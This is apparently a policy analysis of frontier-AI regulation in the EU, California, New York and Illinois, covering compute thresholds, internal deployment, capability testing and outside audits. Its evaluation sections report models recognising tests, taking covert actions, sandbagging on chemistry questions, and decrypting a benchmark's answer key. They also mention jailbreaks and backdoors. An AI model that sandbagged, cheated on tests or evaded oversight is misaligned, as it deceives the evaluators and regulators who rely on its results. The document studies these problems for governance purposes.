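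**Specialised models.** The EU's duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission says, for example, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to predict the weather or play chess falls outside the rules because its abilities are narrow. The state laws likewise cover only models trained on broad data and designed for generality. A model trained solely on genetic sequences would probably fall outside all four regimes, no matter how much compute it used or how useful it was to someone designing a pathogen. This gap was part of Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, and none of the later state laws addresses it.

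### Is compute a good proxy?

SB 53 includes useful criteria for judging its own threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Compute does well on the first two. A company reserves its chips before a large training run, so it can estimate a model's training compute, unlike its capabilities, before the model exists. The European Commission also likes that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. A rule based on size alone would miss a fairly small model trained on an enormous amount of text.

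Compute is harder to verify. Developers rarely publish how much they used, so outsiders have to estimate it from hints about chips and training time, unless governments monitor the use of computing power themselves.

The more serious problem is that compute measures what goes into a model, not what it can do. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. The threshold also starts to catch models that are no longer remarkable, because developers keep using more compute for training.

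The number of models a law covers depends heavily on the threshold it sets. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS reports three models above 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more fall between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that in practice the California and New York laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI, but this is doubtful because Epoch can count only the models whose compute it can estimate. The absence of Anthropic and Google from the top group more likely reflects missing information than small training runs.

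The number of models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP will probably rise quickly. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though it does not name the analysts. If the projections are right, the threshold will soon cover many more systems than the few that Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

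The rules on which models are covered are easier to change in the EU than in the American states. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold or add benchmarks to it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new statute. The Commission also treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so the developer of an older model can argue that the model has fallen behind. In the American states, officials can recommend new definitions, but legislators must enact them. New York's first report with recommendations is due in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029.

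Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter, mainly because a developer can apply it before training begins. It works much better when a regulator can also cover models below the threshold and exempt models above it, as the Commission can. But the Commission has to learn about a dangerous small model in time to designate it.

### When the duties begin

The EU's rules nearly meet the researchers' request for scrutiny from the start of development. A developer should estimate its total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though the model does not yet exist. If it expects to stay below the threshold, it should keep monitoring its compute use in case the total grows. The Commission also expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life cycle, which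 starts with the large pretraining run.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place those models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that plans to sell its model has good reason to comply from the first day of training, but one that intends to keep its model in-house can argue that the duties never begin.

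The state laws also apply before a model is released, though less clearly. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute, so a lawyer could argue that an incident halfway through the run does not yet involve a frontier model.

The public report on a model is due later still, when the developer deploys the model by making it available to a third party. Sharing it with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and Illinois also exempts sharing for research. A company can therefore use a frontier model internally for as long as it likes without publishing a report on it.

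### Why internal use is a separate risk

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat a system as internally deployed, rather than still in development, when it is already doing useful work but only inside the company that built it. Casper also co-wrote the argument for process regulation discussed earlier.

One concern is that companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards. Some use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer would receive, such as permission to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs or instruct other AI systems. An employee with the right access could direct such a system towards a harmful goal, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

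Companies also use their models to build the next ones, and some legislators have proposed restricting this use. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. They also cite OpenAI's goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced that month that it had met this goal. If a model with a hidden flaw helps design its successor, the flaw could affect products the public later uses, and outsiders would have had no chance to notice it.

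Customers complain about a public product, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates, but none of this happens with an internal system. Kwon and Casper add that a company's best internal model may be more valuable to thieves than anything it has released, and that competition gives the company a reason to skip security measures that would slow its staff down.

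Internal use is less worrying in some ways, because a company knows who its employees are and controls the computers they use, so it can sensibly allow them things it would not allow an anonymous customer. Strict rules could also burden legitimate research, which is hard to separate from operational use when the same system does both. Kwon and Casper acknowledge these difficulties, and their paper analyses legal texts but does not try to measure how often internal use goes wrong. The agent incidents of 2026 provide some of the missing evidence, since the most prominent one happened during a test, before a rule that began only at release would have applied.

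### What the laws require for internal use

The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems apply when a company puts a system into service, including for its "own use". The rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper link the two through Recital 97, an explanatory passage under which a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Since companies usually have to connect an internal model to tools and data before it is useful, Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models doing operational work.

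They also read the Act's research exemption narrowly. It covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, such as a deliberately flawed model for safety experiments. They think it should not cover a model that speeds up commercial product development.

The European Commission's guidelines support part of Kwon and Casper's conclusion, though Kwon and Casper do not discuss them on this point. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs part of a company's customer service would clearly qualify. It is harder to say whether a model that only helps researchers design its successor is "essential" to a product that does not exist yet.

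Even if the Act covers an internal model, regulators may learn little about it. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must send the Commission a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market. For systems that stay inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive the safety framework, which describes the company's processes only in general terms. Regulators would also receive reports of serious incidents, which the Code requires at every stage of a model's life.

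**California and the laws modelled on it.** SB 53 deals with internal use more explicitly. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

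New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same duties as California, but usefully tightened the rule for changing the quarterly schedule. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In the other two states, the agency must also agree.

All of these duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that keeps its best model to itself earns nothing from selling access to it, so without another large source of income it may stay below that threshold and have no duty to report on internal use. Because the leading companies now earn far more than $500 million, this exception matters mostly for well-funded newcomers.

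### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps that recur across the four.

Neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensive" internal use. The term could depend on how many employees use a model, for how long, or how far the company relies on its work. A model can go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone making a decision that would prompt a review. Because New York's act requires some link to the state, it might not cover a model used only in a San Francisco office. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

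Another gap is that internal systems keep changing after a company has assessed them. Companies usually release public products in versions because customers want stability, but an internal model can receive new training data and tools every day. Many small changes may together alter its abilities considerably, even if no single change seemed important. The Code of Practice handles this better than a fixed schedule would, because it ties reassessment to changes in capability, tools or compute. But in both Europe and the states, the developer decides which changes are significant.

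The third gap is that regulators have limited means of learning about internal models. An agency can demand documents about an internal model only if it already knows that the model exists and that the law covers it, but it often needs the documents to establish those facts. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal systems. The quarterly reports are only summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the California or New York law for checking them against the underlying data.

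Illinois passed its law six months after their paper. The law's yearly audits should partly fill this third gap, because they also cover the duties on internal use and the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audits would not establish that a company's procedures are strict enough, or what "extensive" means.

Kwon and Casper describe several possible remedies without choosing between them. Legislators could base duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk directly, but regulators would again depend on the company's own description. Alternatively, the duties could apply once a company's total computation from running a model internally passes a threshold. That would be easier to verify and harder to evade, but a company that runs a harmless model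 all day could reach the threshold long before one that uses a dangerous model briefly.

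## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A compute threshold picks out models that might be dangerous, but someone has to test a particular model to learn whether it is. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for such testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 researchers, who included Yoshua Bengio, worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

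The researchers wanted developers to run alignment evaluations as well as capability evaluations. An alignment evaluation would measure whether a model tends to use its dangerous abilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it or by resisting shutdown. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had the wrong goals.

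The test results were meant to guide developers' decisions. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or older models to try to forecast what the new one could do. It would test again at regular intervals during the run, and a sufficiently worrying result would justify a pause. The developer could then look for the cause, change its training methods or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to promise customers or investors a release date, because that would make it harder to stop. They also suggested that regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, and that in "mature governance regimes" a risky training run could need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

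### How a capability evaluation runs

Methods vary between companies and between risks, but a typical evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluators describe a route to harm. Suppose a person with a biology degree but no experience with viruses wants to produce a known pathogen. The evaluators work out which steps would normally defeat that person.
2. They design tasks that stand in for those steps, because the real ones would be dangerous or illegal. A task might be to explain why a laboratory procedure failed. For hacking, it might be to break into a practice network with planted weaknesses.
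3. They choose a threshold in advance, often by giving the same tasks to human experts or to novices with a search engine.
4. They set the model up to do as well as it can.
5. They run the tasks many times, score the answers and compare the scores with the threshold.
6. The developer decides what to do, ideally leaving a margin for what the test may have missed.

The fourth step, which specialists call elicitation, strongly affects the result. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on them, even if it could otherwise answer them correctly. Evaluators therefore often use a version without that training. They may also give the model software tools, let it reason for longer, fine-tune it on similar tasks or allow it several attempts.

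Extra attempts alone can change the picture. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The five-attempt figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, as a hacker usually can, and less relevant if each failed attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the practices eight developers report, lists results over five attempts among the methods used in tests for weapons risks.

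Some evaluators measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. The research organisation Active Site ran an uplift trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from the models. The result is a reason for caution about alarming scores on written questions, because laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a modest effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Uplift studies are slow compared with the pace at which companies release models.

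### Why a pass cannot prove absence

If a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 of its attempts, a standard statistical rule lets evaluators be 95% confident that its true success rate on that task is below about 3/300, or 1%. But the true rate could still be 0.1%, since a model with that rate would have a 74% chance of failing all 300 times. At that rate, 100,000 attempts by the public would produce about 100 successes.

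Test results are uncertain because later users may prompt the model differently, give it better tools or train it further. Shevlane and colleagues expected this, so they wanted developers to keep watching for unexpected behaviour after release and to design new tests when they saw any.

If evaluators fail to draw out an ability, the harder they tried, the stronger the evidence that the model lacks it. A week of testing by two people with a standard set of questions is weak evidence that a model can't help an attacker, even if they find nothing. A developer can reasonably be more confident, though still not certain, when a large team with specialist knowledge, custom tools and permission to fine-tune the model finds nothing. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a report gives only the score.

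### Models that recognise a test

In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed "situational awareness" as a dangerous capability. A model with this ability could tell whether it was in training, in a test or in use, and could behave differently in each case. Researchers have since found evidence of models doing both.

Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both humans and models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than in transcripts of ordinary chats.

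A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research showed in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be being tested. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of being tested, covert behaviour fell with greater awareness and rose with less. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred because the model recognised the tests.

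That experiment concerned alignment, where the problem is worst because a model can pass just by behaving well during the test. To spoil a capability evaluation, a model has to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The same collaboration recorded an example in which o3 came across a document implying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at chemistry, and then deliberately gave some wrong answers. The researchers had planted the document, so the example shows that a model can sandbag but gives little idea of how often one would do so unprompted.

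Models can also score higher when they recognise a test. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a test of web research, guessed that the questions came from a benchmark, identified it, then found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. The US government's testing centre at NIST has also written about agents cheating on evaluations. Cheating makes an agent look better at the intended task than it is, but evaluators should also want to know that it can find and decrypt an answer key.

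Evaluators can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them, fine-tune a model on correct answers so that it stops holding back, or look in its internal workings for signs that it has recognized a test. The last two methods require more access than most outsiders get. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, unless it cheated, so a bad result is still informative. Reassuring results have become harder to interpret, and developers rely on these results when they release a model.

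### What the laws require developers to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Few standardised protocols exist for these risks, so most of the detail on how to test comes from the Code of Practice.

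The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes close to what Shevlane and colleagues asked for. It covers a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and describes evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, these methods must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test, and must match what likely attackers could do. For example, if criminals could afford to fine-tune a stolen model, testing it with prompts alone would not be enough.

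Developers have some room to avoid this requirement. A signatory can use a less advanced method if it is enough to rule out the risk "conclusively". This is sensible for a model obviously too weak to be dangerous, but the developer makes that judgement first. "State of the art" is also a relative standard. If nobody knows how to test reliably for loss of control, a developer can meet the standard with an unreliable test. Because the Code is voluntary, a company can also reject it and argue that other methods satisfy Article 55.

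The Commission has only recently been able to examine such arguments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it could demand information about models or access to them from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 regulates testing much less directly. In the text reproduced by AGORA, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it "approaches" matters including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under that framework and their results. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording.

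A company could hardly comply without testing anything, since it has to assess its thresholds somehow and follow its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds, the tasks and the amount of effort. A developer that wanted to do the minimum could:

- ask a fixed set of written questions and never let the model use tools or make repeated attempts;
- test only the finished product, with its refusals in place;
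- skip alignment evaluations for public release, if its framework promises none;
- report that the model stayed below the company's threshold, without giving scores or sample answers.

The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could not legally lie about the results. Legislators softened this rule with a late change to the bill that exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Another change removed assessments of internal use from the public reports.

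Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough when several companies have already reported a greater risk that their models could help create biological threats. The advocacy group writes that developers publish the results of the assessments "they conduct", which is the law's main limitation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that SB 53 aligns only partly or vaguely with a set of principles for governing AI through its life cycle.

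There is a decent argument for California's approach of making companies describe their testing methods. Tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly, and a method written into a statute in 2025 might already be useless or easy to game. Requiring descriptions lets outsiders compare methods and leaves room for better ones. The EU has sought the same flexibility by putting a general duty to test well in the Act and the details in a Code that is easier to revise. That seems the better solution, because the duty stays in place while the methods change.

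### Results before and after safeguards

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of pathogen tasks when evaluators use a version that doesn't refuse requests. After the developer adds safeguards, including refusal training and a filter that blocks dangerous answers, it solves only 2% of the same tasks. (These figures are invented.) The lower score estimates what an ordinary user would get from the product, while the higher score estimates what a person could get after stealing the weights or finding a way around the safeguards.

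The gap between the 2% and the 60% depends on the safeguards holding. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Some of the newer systems took the institute's experts far longer to break, so safeguards help. But a reader who sees only the 2% can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking it. For an open-weight model the 60% matters more, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals.

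Under the Code of Practice, a developer's report to the Commission must compare the risk the model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses when its abilities are fully drawn out. The report must also explain how the evaluators drew out those abilities and include random samples of the test inputs and outputs, which would help an official notice a badly designed test. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

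None of the state laws asks for the two results separately.

| | EU, under the Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Method of testing | At least state of the art | The developer's choice |
| Effort to draw out hidden ability | Required | Not specified |
| Tests of the model's tendencies | Required where relevant to the risk | Not specified for public release |
| Results before and after safeguards | Compared in the report to the Commission | Not specified |
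| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary | Summaries of assessments and their results |

The state laws are stricter than the EU's rules in one respect, since they require developers to publish whether or not publication is necessary. Some leading developers have voluntarily published results for versions of their models without safeguards. The state laws would let them leave those results out next time, unless they had promised in their frameworks to publish them.

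### Testing by governments

Government testers don't share a company's interest in releasing its model, and they may know things about weapons and hacking that a company cannot. Britain and the United States both set up testing bodies around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was renamed again in autumn 2026 to include the words "Super Intelligence".

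Both need companies' cooperation to test a model before release. CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On its website, the centre describes its agreements as voluntary and its evaluations as unclassified, with a focus on "demonstrable risks". It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control.

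CAISI needs no agreement to test models that anyone can download. NIST, its parent agency, lists assessments of several Chinese open-weight models in 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These assessments help companies decide whether to use the models, but they come too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading, because the weights are already public. American officials are still working out how to do uplift studies, one of the main kinds of test, and NIST is collecting comments on draft guidance for them until February 2027.

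The British institute's voluntary access to models has been precarious. The Trump administration at one point asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. It had reversed that request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph article summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies that matter most to Britain's testers are American, so the US government can interrupt the testing without changing any law.

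President Trump added a second American channel on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as selected operators of critical infrastructure. Many descriptions of the order wrongly imply that this period runs up to public release.

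The order differs from the 2023 proposal. Shevlane and colleagues wanted a minimum time for testing, but the order sets a maximum of 30 days. Its benchmarks cover hacking but not biological weapons or a model's own tendencies. Companies can decline to take part, and those that do take part can release their models whatever the government finds. The order also expressly forbids interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

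Officials finished the testing framework in early August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

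It is reasonable to keep the test tasks secret, because developers could train their models on published tasks and hackers might learn from them. Neither reason explains why the public can't know which risks the government tests for, or which companies have agreed to take part.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord that covers more than the June order. Companies are to monitor both capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator check that their controls work. These terms are closer to the 2023 proposal than anything in the June order. The accord is entirely voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding.

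### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory evaluation

On the day of the June order, OpenAI proposed a stronger measure in a blueprint for federal legislation. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. The centre would assess each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, giving officials the before-and-after comparison that state laws lack. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

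CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". If it missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision critique two weeks later. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the mandatory evaluation is close to advisory because the evaluator can't withhold permission. A developer that disagreed with a warning could publish it and release the model anyway. Khan thinks publicity and later liability would be a workable way to enforce most of the framework, but not where catastrophes are at stake, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

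The deadline makes this worse, because CAISI would be most likely to miss it, and the requirement would be weakest, when several companies released powerful models at once. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. She accepts a legitimate liberal reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers, but considers the lack of any firm block on release a real loss of safety.

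Her other main objection is that there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measurements with the companies it evaluates. Excluding those companies would be foolish because they have most of the expertise, but whoever designs the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say. She also warns against displacing state laws before the federal tests are ready, which might leave neither working for a time.

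Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. That would answer Khan's objection about the lack of a power to stop deployment. It would also make errors in the tests more harmful, because a false alarm could keep a harmless product off the market, and a model that hid its abilities during the evaluation would go on sale with the government's approval.

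## Outside auditors and their access to models

Government testing centres can examine only some models, and in the United States and Britain they mostly need the developer's consent. Researchers on extreme risks also wanted private auditors and academics to check developers' work. People call nearly all of these checks "audits", although they include three different activities.

In model testing, outsiders examine the model itself, for example to see whether it can help someone make a pathogen. In a compliance audit, they review the company's records and procedures to check whether it did what the law or its own safety framework requires. Independent research is work that the company has neither commissioned nor agreed to, usually on a product already on sale.

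Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask every new model 200 written questions about virology before release. A compliance auditor could correctly confirm that the staff asked all 200 and published the right scores, and still miss problems that other people might catch. A model tester might find that the questions were too easy, and that the model can also work out why a real experiment failed. After release, a student might discover that the model answers questions in a less common language that it refuses to answer in English.

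Even specialists blur the distinction between these activities. The new Illinois law requires a compliance audit, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the duty as "safety audits of frontier AI models", and CSIS discusses it under third-party model evaluation.

### Levels of access

How much a model tester can find depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compared the options. (Casper and two of these co-authors later wrote the argument for process regulation.)

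With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and study its outputs, much as a customer can. The auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks to try. Casper and colleagues note that such tests have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Safeguards can also hide what the model has learned, unless the developer agrees to switch them off.

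Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. This helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. An auditor who can only collect outputs would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 95%

An auditor who can see a model's token probabilities can directly calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens. This works only for a wording the auditor already has in mind, and other wordings may be just as dangerous.

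White-box access is full access to a model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change in one part of the computation would alter the result. Software can use the gradients to find prompts that make the model fail. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a person is unlikely to think of them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing prompts this way on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. An outsider without white-box access can use the same method, but the attack may not work on the closed model.

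Auditors can also change a model's activations directly, which may expose bad behaviour that nobody has found a prompt for, or read the activations to see what information they contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user's opinions. A black-box auditor can tell the model that the user is conservative, then liberal, and compare the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can distinguish the two cases using the model's internal state. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics, though not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

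An auditor who can fine-tune a model can undo its refusal training and find out what knowledge someone could get from its weights if they were stolen or available to download. An auditor limited to prompts may see only the refusals.

Researchers do not fully agree on these terms. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box method, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, and as white-box only when the auditor also chooses the mathematical objective. A contract or regulation should therefore list the methods an auditor may use, since "grey-box access" could mean anything from seeing a few probabilities to retraining the model.

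With on-site access, the auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises, where the developer can allow unrestricted white-box work without letting the weights leave the building. The alternative is a remote interface through which auditors can run white-box methods but can't copy the model. It supports only the operations its designers have provided for. Casper and colleagues expect on-site auditors to work more flexibly, which matters when auditors need to follow up a strange result with a test that nobody planned.

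Some problems are hard to find by probing the model. For these, Casper and colleagues want "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, documents, training data and internal test results. Researchers who inspected data sets, for instance, found child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training data. Internal test results also help auditors focus on what the company has not tested. Companies may share very little of this. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested an OpenAI model, it received an assurance that its findings did not contradict the company's own. That assurance is useful, but it does not let an outsider judge whether the company's tests were any good.

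Shallower access has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but notes that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is a good argument when an audit is meant to assess what ordinary customers will experience, but audits for extreme risks more often need to assess what a determined attacker could do. The case for deeper access is strongest for fine-tuning, because it tests what someone could do with stolen or downloadable weights, and weaker for reading a model's activations, where the methods are less mature.

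### How third-party duties fared in the bills

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring the use of outside evaluators, then dropped the requirement. The table below gives CSIS's account of the American history.

| Text | Earlier versions | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No duty at first; legislators added one in July 2025 | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
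| New York RAISE Act | Duty in the initial bill | Disclosure only |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 (pending) | | Disclosure only |
| Illinois SB 315 | | Yearly outside audit |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending) | | Outside audit or evaluation |

New York's audit requirement met fierce opposition. California legislators added one to their bill a month after the governor's expert report proposed third-party evaluation, then removed it before final passage. CSIS concludes that such requirements are fragile when industry opposes them, and that Michigan's may not survive either.

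An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, proposed a narrower audit, in which the auditor would have reported each year on whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. Under SB 315, the auditor also checks the developer's public reports and other disclosures.

### What Illinois requires

The duty applies to large frontier developers, the companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

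Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section covers the safety framework, the public report on each new model, the quarterly summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Other sections set deadlines for reporting incidents and protect whistleblowers, so the auditor need not check compliance with those rules, except where the company's framework covers the same subjects.

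Auditors must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. In their report, they must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first reports until well after January 2028.

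The Act does not make clear whether an auditor could insist on testing a model. It grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but does not mention the model itself. An auditor deciding whether a company's published test results are misleading might reasonably ask to repeat a test, and the company could answer that its logs are enough. Most audits will probably rely on documents.

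Even so, a compliance audit can support model testing indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test its models, the auditor must check that they did. The audit report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. Casper and colleagues wanted this sort of disclosure because a reader can't interpret a finding of no problems without knowing how thoroughly the auditor looked.

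Under the Act's equivalence rules, Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal law instead of the state audit requirement, but only if that law requires outside audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

### What the EU Code requires

EU rules come closer to what Bengio and colleagues asked for. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but lets them do so in-house. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, and drafters argued over it for months. The first draft called for the EU's AI Office and suitable third parties to test models independently before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Companies objected that a duty to use outside evaluators went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, insisted that companies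 should not "grade their own homework". There was talk of removing the requirement, but it stayed in the final text, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The final wording, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

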